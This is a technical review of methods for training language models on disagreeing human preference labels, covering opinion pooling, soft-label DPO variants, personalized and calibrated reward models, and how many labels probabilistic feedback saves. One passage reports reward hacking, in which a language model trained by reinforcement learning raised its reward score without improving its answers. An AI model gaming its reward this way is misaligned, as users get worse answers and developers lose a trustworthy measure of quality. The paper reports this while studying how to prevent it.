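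Coyne argues that developers can't combine authority with extension, because screening annotators for agreement with the designers removes the independence that gives them authority. Coyne instead proposes a separate process for each quality of an answer, with evidence used for medication doses and offensiveness, mainly extension for tone, and authority for whether a model should take a stance on political controversies. The developer then has to decide how much each quality matters, which Coyne acknowledges raises the question of the annotators' role again.

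### The case for one model

A developer often doesn't know what kind of person is asking a question, so a single model may have to serve everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al.) adds that a shared standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual taste. One model is also cheaper to train and test than many.

They give an example with three equally common types of people who read summaries. The rewards are as follows.

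| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The average favours short and long summaries equally. Ordinary training follows the Borda count instead, which slightly favours medium ones, although only type C likes those best.

Shirali and colleagues argue for ranking answers by their average reward. People's choices reveal only the differences between their rewards, so a developer can add 10 to all of type A's rewards without contradicting any of type A's choices. The ranking shouldn't depend on such an arbitrary constant. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, only an average, with equal or unequal weights, guarantees this. They consider equal weights the natural choice, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Like any average of reward gaps, this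 one gives decisive people extra influence.

Anonymous votes aren't enough to determine the ranking by average reward, and Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of how people choose. They also work out what further information would help.

| What the developer knows about annotators | What direct training can achieve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No reliable ranking by average reward |
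| Which pairs of votes came from the same person | An approximate correction to DPO |
| A vote from every type on every comparison | The correct policy, but only from unanimous votes |

The correction works by estimating how much people's reward gaps vary. DPO treats the share of people who choose A as σ(m), where m is their average gap. A better approximation is

share ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

where V is the variance of the gaps and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. If half of people have a gap of 2 and the other half have a gap of 0, then m = 1 and V = 1. The uncorrected formula predicts a share of 73% and the corrected one predicts 69%, which matches the true figure. Pairs of votes from the same person reveal V because people with different tastes are consistent in their differences. Someone who has chosen a long answer once is more likely than average to choose one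 again.

If every type votes on each comparison, the average gap can be calculated exactly. Suppose two types have gaps of +4 and −1. They both choose A 26.4% of the time and both choose B 1.3% of the time. The ratio is about 20, or e³. Its exponent, 3, is the sum of the two gaps, so halving it gives the correct average of 1.5. This method ignores split votes, and Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must do the same. With ten types who are all indifferent, only about one comparison in 500 would be unanimous.

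They tested this method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they redrew the simulated votes for each comparison until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

A developer can use all the votes by fitting a reward model to each type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data, but this requires training and storing several models. Honest soft labels could need less training and storage, because their geometric pool already gives the average reward gap. Shirali and colleagues did not test this.

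### Protecting the worst-off group

Averaging can give a small group little influence. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model's error for a group is larger when the group's preferences are more unusual and when the group is a smaller share of the population. For example, suppose 20% of people favour an answer at 90% and the other 80% favour it at 30%. The linear pool is 42%, which is 48 points from the minority's view but only 12 points from the majority's.

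They illustrated this with film reviews. Most of the simulated annotators preferred positive sentiment, while a minority preferred brevity. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

Their alternative first learns a separate reward model for each group with expectation–maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating which group gave which feedback and refitting each group's model. It then trains one language model to maximize the reward of whichever group has the lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this method outperformed existing ones on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. In the summary example, it would produce medium summaries, which give every type a reward of 1.

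The theorem from Shirali and colleagues rules out this approach unless the developer first puts the groups' rewards on a common scale. Adding 10 to all the rewards of types A and C changes none of their choices, but it makes type B the worst off whatever the model writes. The best policy is then to write short summaries, type B's favourite. A developer could set every group's reward for the starting model to zero and compare gains from there, but choosing that baseline is a judgment about fairness, which preference data cannot supply.

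A tiny group can also decide the outcome. If 1% of people gain slightly from an answer that everyone else dislikes, the rule may select that answer as long as the 1% remain the worst off. The result therefore depends heavily on how many groups the developer allows.

Protecting the worst-off also requires knowing how strongly people feel, which a single vote per person doesn't show. In their survey of social choice, Halpern and colleagues point out that a 50–50 result can come from general indifference or from an even split between strong opposing preferences. A developer who wants to avoid serious losses would treat these two cases differently.

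### A reward model for each person or cluster

Developers can avoid choosing a compromise by fitting several reward models and training a language model on each. Park and colleagues propose a personalized version in which everyone shares a set of learned features and each person has their own weights on them. Suppose a language model represents each answer with 4,096 numbers, a shared linear layer reduces these to 10 features, and there are 1,000 people. The shared layer and personal weights total about 51,000 parameters, and each new user adds 10. Giving each person 4,096 separate weights would take about 4.1 million.

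Their other version sorts people into K clusters and fits one reward model to each. Each person joins the cluster whose model best predicts their choices. Park and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total reward that people lose compared with having an ideal model each. Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, the bound is proportional to

N · [ K · k · log(n/k)/n + D² ]^(1/4)

where N is the number of people, n is the number of comparisons from each, k is the number of features, and D is the average mismatch between a person's preferences and those of their cluster. More clusters increase the first term (variance), because there is more to estimate from the same data. They reduce D (bias), because people share a model with others who are more like them. A single cluster brings back the ordinary pooled model.

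When the first term dominates, halving the bound for clustering takes roughly 16 times as many comparisons per person, compared with about 4 times as many for personalized models. Park and colleagues attribute the slower improvement mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible way of assigning people to clusters, so clustering may do better in practice.

They tested both versions on a public dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They used the five most active workers, with 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for testing, and sorted the workers into two clusters. With LLaMA3 8B, both versions predicted the workers' choices significantly better than a single reward model did (p < 0.006), provided that training could adjust the model's upper layers and not just the final one.

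This is evidence that annotators differ in predictable ways, but not necessarily in their values. Coyne classifies the project that collected these comparisons as extension, because its researchers used their own judgment to define a good summary. By that standard, a personalized reward model may be learning each worker's habitual mistakes. The experiment also used hard labels from people who had each made thousands of comparisons, far more than most users would provide.

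Another weakness of clusters is that people who agree on one subject may disagree on another. Personalized models usually require the developer to record who gave each label. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to avoid this by learning common directions of disagreement from anonymous data and then adapting to each user.

The social objection to personalization is that it may entrench division. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a system can reflect a wide range of views overall while each user hears only their own. A pooled model at least exposes people to answers that others prefer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise in which personalized reward models serve as jurors. This keeps individual views separate for longer, but the developer still needs a rule for combining the jurors'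 verdicts.

### Reward models that vote like the population

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose a small set of reward models whose preferences are divided in the same proportions as the population's. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, then reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. They call this *pairwise calibration*. The method uses the share of annotators who prefer each option in a pair as a soft label and doesn't require their identities.

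The researchers prove that the number of reward models needed to reach an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The logic is similar to that of an opinion poll. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). Eight people would give a typical error of up to 18 percentage points, and 100 people up to 5. Finding a set that matches the population perfectly is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers build one step by step, training each new reward model to correct the error left by the earlier ones.

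On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models built on Llama-3-8B often matched the vote shares better than any single deterministic reward model could. That baseline is easy to beat because it can only assign each answer 0% or 100% of the votes, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can predict a 70% share on its own. Unlike a single Bradley–Terry model, a set can be used to train several language models that behave differently.

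A developer can show users answers from all these language models, let users choose one, or pick one at random for each request. The next table shows the average reward for each type of reader in the summary example, ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Approach | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (short or long at random) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Worst-off group first (medium) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
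| Calibrated set, one model picked at random | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Calibrated set, users choose | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| One model per type | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Letting users choose does best here because the three reward models happen to match the three types, which pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose half of people prefer formal answers and half prefer brief ones, and the developer knows only these two shares. One reward model could favour formal, brief answers and the other casual, long ones, even if everyone who likes formality also likes length. The models would then reproduce both shares, but neither would match anyone's preferences on both formality and length.

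Halpern and colleagues keep the set small, partly to limit the echo chambers that full personalization could create. They don't recommend matching the population on every subject, and write that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive questions.

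## How is a pooled probability used to train a model?

Pooling the annotators' opinions on a pair of answers gives a single probability p that A is better than B. Developers can use p as a target, so that training stops changing the model's preference for A once it reaches p. Or they can use p as a weight, so that training always moves the model towards the likelier winner, but by less when p is close to 0.5. Researchers disagree about which is better, and the main experiment on the question used labels from an AI.

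### Fitting the probability

A reward model can be trained toward p using the cross-entropy loss with p as a soft label. The slope of this loss with respect to the reward gap g is σ(g) − p. With a label of 0.6, the slope reaches zero at a gap of about 0.41, so the loss no longer pushes the gap higher or lower.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on datasets where several people judged each pair. The paper compares two Bradley–Terry reward models, one trained on the share of annotators who chose A and the other on the majority vote. Both started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table shows how often each model picked the right answer on two benchmarks. RewardBench consists mostly of pairs with one clearly better answer, while PPE-P comes from people's votes between chatbots.

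| Training data | Label | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Share of votes | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Majority vote | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Share of votes | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority vote | 77.7% | 60.3% |

Soft labels did better than majority-vote labels in three of the four comparisons, but the largest difference was in the fourth, where majority-vote labels did better. Soft labels had a clearer advantage in calibration, which majority-vote labels tended to worsen.

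Fang and colleagues then used the reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small language model. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, judged the results in place of a human. When they used the reward models only to pick the best of several answers, hard and soft labels did about equally well. Under reinforcement learning, the language model trained on rewards from the hard, majority-vote labels soon got worse. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score without improving its answers. Soft labels had produced smaller reward gaps, which probably left less to exploit.

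The equivalent for DPO is *conservative DPO*, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023 as a way to cope with mislabelled pairs. It is the same cross-entropy loss, with DPO's version of the reward gap as g:

loss = −p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g)

If g overshoots the target, the update reverses and pulls it back.

When training stops at 60%, the language model can still write A much more than 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained one writes A 98% of the time that it writes one of the two. The figure would be 60% only at β = 1.

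### Drawing a winner on each pass

Park and colleagues propose an algorithm called POP-DPO, for "probabilistic opinion pooling DPO". On each pass through the data, it pools the annotators' probabilities for a pair of answers into a single probability p that answer A is better. It then draws a new winner at random, choosing A with probability p, and takes a few ordinary DPO steps, treating the result as a hard label.

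Averaged over the draw, the loss is p times the loss when A wins plus (1 − p) times the loss when B wins. This is the conservative DPO loss, so the two methods have the same target, but drawing a winner adds noise. The slope from a single draw is σ(g) − 1 if A wins and σ(g) if B wins. Its average matches the slope of the conservative DPO loss, and its variance is p(1 − p). *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the general version for any number of categories.

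With p = 0.6 and a starting gap of 0, conservative DPO pushes towards A with a strength of 0.1. POP-DPO pushes with a strength of 0.5, towards A 60% of the time and towards B 40% of the time. This randomness is greatest when p is close to 0.5 and disappears when p is 0 or 1.

Over thousands of similar pairs, these errors mostly cancel. For any one pair, the error depends on how often the algorithm draws a new winner. With one pass, 40% of the pairs labelled 0.6 have B as their only winner. With three passes, 28% of them have the same winner every time, so training treats them as unanimous.

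Park and colleagues report no test of POP-DPO, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the same idea on photographs. They trained an image classifier for 200 passes on CIFAR-10H, which has roughly 51 human labels per image. The classifier's error (cross-entropy against those labels) was 0.510 with soft labels, 0.505 with a label drawn afresh on each pass, and 0.728 with majority votes. The difference between soft labels and fresh draws could easily be due to chance.

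However, the draws had to be replaced often. When the researchers kept each draw for 50 passes, the error rose from 0.503 to 0.669. That schedule allows only four draws per image. A language model would get about as many per example in a typical fine-tuning run, though it would have less time to memorise each one.

Random draws may work better than soft labels when there are few annotators. With five votes per image, random draws gave an error of 0.560, compared with 0.586 for soft labels, and did better in all five pairs of runs. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tried cycling through the recorded votes in a fixed order, which worked about as well. Preference datasets often have only three to five votes per pair, so it would be worth testing whether this advantage holds for language models. Apart from this possible advantage, there is little reason to prefer POP-DPO, because conservative DPO makes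 the same average update without the noise and needs no extra computation.

### Using the probability as a weight

Geometric DPO, from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, replaces the winner's likelihood with a blend of both answers' likelihoods, π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p), and the loser's with the reverse, π(A)^(1−p) · π(B)^p. It does the same for the starting model. Taking the logarithm of the ratio leaves the ordinary DPO gap multiplied by p − (1 − p), so the loss is

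loss = −log σ((2p − 1) · g)

The factor 2p − 1 is 1 when the preference is certain (p = 1), 0.2 when p = 0.6, and 0 for a tie (p = 0.5). The name is confusing because the geometric average combines the likelihoods of two answers and is unrelated to the geometric pool of annotators' opinions. The label p can come from any pooling rule.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, put the same factor outside the logarithm:

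loss = −(2p − 1) · log σ(g)

This simply makes a pair labelled 0.6 count one fifth as much as a certain one.

With either of these losses, it matters whether the developer pools the labels before training. Suppose one annotator gives A 90% and another gives it 30%, averaging 60%. Geometric DPO settles at a gap of about 1.05 if trained on the separate labels, because their gradients cancel there, but it keeps pushing towards A indefinitely if trained on the average. Conservative DPO, like any cross-entropy loss, has the same target whether or not the labels are pooled first.

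### One pair with a label of 0.6

The next table is for a single pair with a pooled label of 0.6. The "push" is how strongly the loss raises the gap, and a negative push lowers it. The last three columns assume the gap starts at 0 and changes at a rate equal to the push.

| Method | Push at gap 0 | Push at gap 2 | Gap at time 10 | Gap at time 100 | Gap at time 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label DPO (A wins) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 4.57 | 6.90 |
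| Conservative DPO | 0.10 | −0.28 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Confidence-weighted DPO | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 2.90 | 5.28 |
| Geometric DPO | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 6.53 | 18.1 |

All three soft-label methods start with the same gradient, one fifth the size of the hard-label gradient. Conservative DPO then settles at a reward margin of 0.41, while the other two keep increasing the margin.

Geometric DPO eventually drives the gap further than hard labels do. Multiplying the gap by 0.2 makes the loss behave as if the gap were still small, so the push hardly fades as the gap grows. Once the gap passes about 2.5, the push is stronger than the hard-label push. Equivalently, the factor 2p − 1 effectively lowers β for close pairs, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

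In real training, other pairs share the same parameters and developers stop after a few passes, so the early columns are more realistic. Over short runs, geometric DPO reduces the influence of near-ties, but it does so by updating the model slowly on those pairs. A long enough run would undo the effect for any pair that isn't an exact tie.

### Should the model match the split or write the better answer?

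*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators persistently disagree, a model should learn to match the distribution of their labels, because that distribution estimates the true probabilities far better than any one person's label. One of its main examples is natural language inference, judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that task the model's output is the probability itself, whereas a language model has to write an answer.

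The geometric DPO paper argues that fitting preferences accurately can make a model's text worse, which it calls an objective mismatch. In its toy example, a model chooses among 100 actions, and the training data have two peaks, one of them among low-reward actions. A model trained with the conservative loss learns the preferences accurately, but its most likely action still has a low reward. The hard-label and geometric losses exaggerate the reward gaps and shift the model towards better actions.

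This example depends on how heavily training weights the reward. The toy model chooses each action in proportion to its frequency in the data times exp(reward), which corresponds to β = 1. Dividing the same accurate rewards by a small enough β would also shift the model to the best actions. The example therefore shows only that accurate rewards need enough weight, not that accuracy is the wrong goal.

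The researchers also compared the methods on real text by training PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get soft labels from an AI judge: averaging repeated choices, asking for a number, or using the probabilities the judge assigns to the tokens that represent each answer. The PaLM experiments used token probabilities, averaged over both orders of the answers. On standard datasets these labels clustered between 0.95 and 1, so the researchers created more closely matched pairs by pairing the winning answers with new ones from PaLM 2-L.

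The table shows how often each trained model's answer beat a reference answer from PaLM 2-L, which also acted as judge. Plasma Plan is a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film. Its "skewed" version leaves out labels of 0.8 or more. IPO is another hard-label method, which aims for the same finite gap on every pair.

| Dataset | Hard-label DPO | Hard-label IPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
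|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 20.4% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic helpful | 86.2% | 91.1% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic harmless | 75.4% | 80.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 56.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 84.8% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric DPO beat hard-label DPO by about two to three points on every dataset, and conservative DPO by up to 18. But IPO with hard labels did better than geometric DPO on the first three datasets and far worse on the planning ones, so the choice of loss can matter more than whether the labels are soft.

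Conservative DPO did worst relative to the other methods on the skewed data, where every label is modest and so sets a small target. With small targets, training changes the model less at a given β. A lower β might fix this, but the published comparison of β values covers only hard-label DPO, which did best at 0.1, and geometric DPO, which did best at 0.3, so it doesn't test this explanation.

Conservative DPO had the highest average accuracy of the three DPO methods at a different task, predicting which of two answers the AI judge would prefer. Geometric DPO came second and hard-label DPO third. Hard-label DPO was right on 94.0% of pairs like those in training, but on only 61.6% of pairs with an answer from GPT-4 and 66.3% of pairs with one from GPT-3.5. A developer who needs a reliable reward model might therefore choose the conservative loss even if geometric DPO produces better text.

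Afzali and colleagues also found evidence for giving close pairs less weight. They trained small models, such as OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and used them to label the rest. Larger models trained on only the most confident 30% of these AI labels did better than models trained on all of them or on human hard labels. Weighting every pair by confidence also worked well. However, the evidence comes from single runs, scored by a reward model instead of people. The confidence is also the small model's, and it may be low because the model can't follow the answers, even when people would agree on which one is better.

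How to treat a near-tie should probably depend on what it means. At p = 0.5, conservative DPO keeps the starting model's odds between the two answers, while geometric DPO ignores the pair. If annotators looked carefully and found the answers equally good, keeping the odds is correct, because equal rewards give no reason to change them. If annotators couldn't tell which answer was better, the label carries little information, and it makes more sense to let clearer pairs determine the odds.

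### Tests with human labels

Human soft labels were left to future work in the geometric DPO experiments. In *FGD-Align* (2026), Pan, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B on pooled labels from people. Their loss is identical in form to conservative DPO, and most of what is new is in how they pool the labels.

One method turns each grade into a "fuzzy number" with a low, middle and high value, so "slightly better" becomes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. It then finds a consensus for each criterion, such as helpfulness, while reducing the influence of outliers. Next it averages the criteria, giving more weight to the ones that annotators agree on. The mean of the three resulting values is the training label.

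This pooling method ranks annotators by how close they are to the consensus and, oddly, gives most of the weight to those in the middle of the ranking. With four annotators and the published settings, the closest and the furthest each get about 7% of the weight, and the two in between get about 42% each.

The low and high values also appear to have no effect. All five grades extend 0.1 on either side of their middle value, so these offsets cancel when the method takes the mean. Yet Pan and colleagues report that fuzzy numbers raised accuracy on MultiPref to 90.0%, from 85.5% with the middle values alone. Under their published formulas, this difference must come from something else, such as variation between training runs.

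The test used 200 pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement from each dataset. Accuracy in the table is for the high-agreement pairs. Separation measures how well the model's uncertainty distinguishes disputed pairs from clear ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Human-labelled dataset | Method | Accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO on majority votes | 79.5% | 0.751 |
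| MultiPref | FGD-Align | 90.0% | 0.812 |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO on majority votes | 92.5% | 0.810 |
| HelpSteer2 | FGD-Align | 96.5% | 0.861 |

These gains reflect the combined effect of two changes, the pooling and the soft-label loss. A third dataset helps separate their effects, although four AI models supplied its labels. On that dataset, DPO on majority votes reached 78.5%, DPO on labels from the new pooling reached 85.5%, and adding the soft-label loss raised this to 90.0%. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of two to three percentage points.

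Pan and colleagues also report much lower accuracy for conservative DPO on MultiPref, 74.0% at best. But that baseline applied the same amount of smoothing to every pair, regardless of how uncertain each one was. A comparison with conservative DPO trained on a plain average of the annotators' grades would better show whether the elaborate pooling is worth using.

Pan and colleagues scored models on disputed pairs by how close the models' probabilities were to 50%. FGD-Align scored 0.9214 on MultiPref, but the untrained Qwen model scored 0.9199, and a model that always answered 50% would get a perfect 1. FGD-Align produced more varied answers than hard-label DPO to prompts on which annotators disagreed, but Pan and colleagues did not test whether those answers were better.

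Their results therefore fit the PaLM experiments, in which models trained with the conservative loss also predicted preferences well. It is still unclear which loss leads to better writing, since no published experiment appears to compare conservative and geometric DPO on pooled human labels with people judging the answers.

### Keeping more of the disagreement

A single pooled probability can hide different kinds of disagreement, and several methods are designed to keep more information. Padmakumar and colleagues add a margin to the reward model's loss, as Meta did for Llama 2. One human annotator decides which answer wins. The margin is calculated from ten synthetic votes by Llama-3 70B and equals |2p − 1|, where p is the share of those votes for one of the answers. A 6–4 split gives a margin of 0.2, and a unanimous vote gives a margin of 1.

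This loss treats disputed pairs differently from the soft-label losses. An even split gives a margin of 0, which leaves the ordinary hard-label loss. Greater agreement only increases the push. At the start of training, the push is 0.50 for an even split and 0.73 for a unanimous vote. The margin ignores which answer the synthetic votes favoured, so if all ten votes contradict the human annotator, the loss pushes hardest towards the answer they rejected.

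Padmakumar and colleagues compared the model's predictions with their annotators' forecasts of how others would vote. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 for the 106 pairs whose prompts have several acceptable answers, but barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799, for the 44 with a single correct answer. The baseline was an existing public model trained on the same data, so part of the gain may come from the new training run rather than the margin.

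Another option is to give each answer a spread of rewards as well as an average. In a Gaussian reward model, answer A has a mean reward r(A) and a standard deviation s(A), and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pooled label of 0.6 could then reflect a small gap with little disagreement or a large gap with a lot. If both standard deviations are 1, the gap is 0.36, and if both are 5, it is 1.79. Comparisons alone can't settle which is right, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number changes no probability.

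Fang and colleagues prove that two extra yes-or-no labels on each answer are enough, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2, and the answer has an 84% probability of clearing the first and a 16% probability of clearing the second. The low bar is then one standard deviation below the mean and the high bar is one above it, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1.

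Adding these labels raised RewardBench accuracy on MultiPref from 73.2% for a plain Gaussian model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges and added new information about which answers are good, so the improvement doesn't show that modelling disagreement helps by itself. On PPE-P, the best of these models reached 58.2%, below the 59.3% for the simple Bradley–Terry model with soft labels.

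The reward model in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes one answer at a time, instead of comparing answers, and predicts what share of people would put that answer in each of six categories.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

The numbers are the rewards that the researchers assigned to the categories. Cross-entropy ignores how far apart the categories are, so they train with an *optimal transport* loss, which measures how much the predicted shares must be moved between categories to match the true ones. Each move adds the size of the share times the difference in reward, and the loss is the smallest possible total. Suppose 90% of people find an answer helpful and harmless, and 10% find it neutral and harmless. If the model gets the 90% right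 but predicts "not helpful, harmless" for the other 10%, the loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it predicts "not helpful, harmful" for them instead, the loss is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

Because "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, confusing them does not change the reward, even though a developer would want to treat a useless answer very differently from a dangerous one.

Reinforcement learning uses only the average reward, so the language model also gets no information about the disagreement. An answer that everyone finds neutral and harmless gets an average reward of 0.5. So does an answer that 87.5% of people find helpful and harmless and the other 12.5% find unhelpful and harmful. This method doesn't penalise the second answer for the disagreement, though a developer could use the predicted shares to do so.

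Li and colleagues had a commercial language model label 24,000 answers from Anthropic's dataset while playing various personas, such as a 50-year-old chief executive. They then trained Llama2-7B on the resulting rewards. They also had people choose the best of five models' answers to prompts from a different dataset.

| Training of Llama2-7B | Share of human choices |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 13.6% |
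| Bradley–Terry reward model | 17.0% |
| Six categories, cross-entropy loss | 17.8% |
| Six categories, Wasserstein loss | 21.9% |
| Six categories, optimal transport loss | 29.7% |

Predicting the whole distribution with cross-entropy barely improved on the ordinary reward model. Most of the improvement came from a loss that accounts for how far apart the categories are.

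## How many labels does probabilistic feedback save?

One annotator's stated probability can be worth 24 votes or slightly less than one, depending mainly on why votes vary. Asking for probabilities removes the randomness in votes if every annotator is torn between the two answers and could vote either way, but it doesn't reduce the variation if each annotator is certain and they disagree with one another.

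### Estimating one average

Suppose a developer wants to know the average probability m that a population gives to answer A over answer B, and asks K randomly chosen annotators. Each annotator has a true opinion p, which has variance V across the population.

Assume for now that a vote is a random draw, so that someone whose opinion is 0.6 votes for A 60% of the time. A randomly chosen annotator then votes for A with probability m, and the variance of that vote is m(1 − m). It has two parts:

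m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + V

The term E[p(1 − p)] is the randomness in each person's own choice, and V is the disagreement between people. Asking for probabilities removes the randomness in the choice but adds reporting noise, with a variance of s². For K annotators,

variance of the vote share = m(1 − m)/K

variance of the average report = (V + s²)/K

One report is therefore worth m(1 − m)/(V + s²) votes. The next table gives three cases with m = 0.6 and reporting noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

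| Opinions in the population | V | Votes that one report is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds 0.6 | 0 | 24 |
| Opinions have a standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| 60% hold 1 and 40% hold 0 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

When 60% of people assign a probability of 1 and 40% assign 0, a vote already captures each person's whole opinion, so reporting noise makes a probabilistic report slightly worse than a vote. Reports save the most labels on pairs where everyone is unsure, and the fewest where people confidently disagree.

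Reports can also be biased. If everyone holds 0.6 but reports are 0.05 too high on average, the expected squared error with K annotators is 0.01/K + 0.0025 for reports and 0.24/K for votes. With five annotators, the typical error is about 7 percentage points for reports and 22 for votes. The two are equally accurate at 92 annotators, and votes are more accurate beyond that.

Few datasets have 92 annotators per pair. But a reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs, and a bias that recurs across them doesn't average out. If annotators add five points to whichever answer comes first, randomising the order cancels the error, but if they add them to the longer answer, the reward model learns to favour length. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this for AI judges. The learned rewards shift when a judge's errors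 correlate with differences in the answers' features, which can happen even if the judge is calibrated overall.

### When people always choose their favourite

Votes behave differently if someone whose opinion is 0.6 votes for A every time. If everyone holds 0.6, the vote share is 100%, and adding annotators never brings it closer to 60%. If opinions follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 69% of people are above one half, so the vote share settles near 69%. If 60% of people hold 1 and 40% hold 0, the vote share still settles near 60%.

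Votes of this kind estimate the share of people who favour A, not the average strength of their opinions. A developer should use votes to estimate the share but needs reports to estimate the average. Real annotators seem to be somewhere in between. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* sometimes changed sides when they saw a pair again, which people with a fixed favourite would never do.

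Consistent choices can still be very informative when the pairs vary. Suppose an annotator cares about both length and warmth and always picks her favourite. Each choice rules out some rates at which she might trade one for the other, and after n varied pairs the remaining range is typically about 1/n as wide. If she sometimes errs at random, the uncertainty usually shrinks only as 1/√n. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) proves a similar speed-up for estimating the parameters of a distribution from samples that a fixed rule labels good or bad. How quickly the advantage fades as labels become noisy is an open question. Her choices also don't reveal the size of her rewards, because doubling them all would not change any choice.

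### How much a label says about a reward gap

A reward model has to learn reward gaps, and votes are less informative about some gaps than others. Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*. With n independent labels, the variance of the best estimate is about 1/(n × the information per label). For a vote z, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap g is z − σ(g). The variance of this slope is the information:

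information per vote = p(1 − p), where p = σ(g)

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the formula for a reward model with several features. The formula multiplies p(1 − p) by a matrix built from the differences between the two answers' features, so a comparison is most informative when those features differ a lot but people's choice between the answers is still uncertain.

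The information is greatest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero near certainty, because the logistic curve flattens out. In 100 votes, the expected number for B falls from 50 to 27 when the gap rises from 0 to 1, but only from 1.8 to 0.7 when the gap rises from 4 to 5, a difference that 100 votes would often fail to show. A near-unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of the gap's size, even though it is strong evidence of which answer is better.

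Reports have a related problem. A small error s in a reported probability p becomes an error of about s/(p(1 − p)) in the reward gap. The next table assumes all annotators share the same opinion. One column fixes the reporting error at 10 percentage points, and the other fixes it in log-odds, at a size that matches 10 points when the opinion is 60%.

| Shared opinion | Reward gap | Information per vote | Votes per report, error constant in points | Votes per report, error constant in log-odds |
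|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 23 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 24 | 24 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.16 | 16 | 36 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.048 | 4.8 | 121 |

A report of 95% is worth about 5 votes if an annotator who means 95% might easily say 85%, and 121 if they would rarely say anything outside 93% to 97%. No published measurement appears to show which assumption is closer to how people report preferences.

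The same ratios apply when a reward model learns from many pairs with one label each, if the model can represent the true rewards. Unbiased soft labels can only help in this setting, because votes are the noisiest unbiased labels possible. A label Z between 0 and 1 satisfies Z² ≤ Z, so if its mean is p, its variance is at most p − p² = p(1 − p), the variance of a vote.

### When the impression itself is noisy

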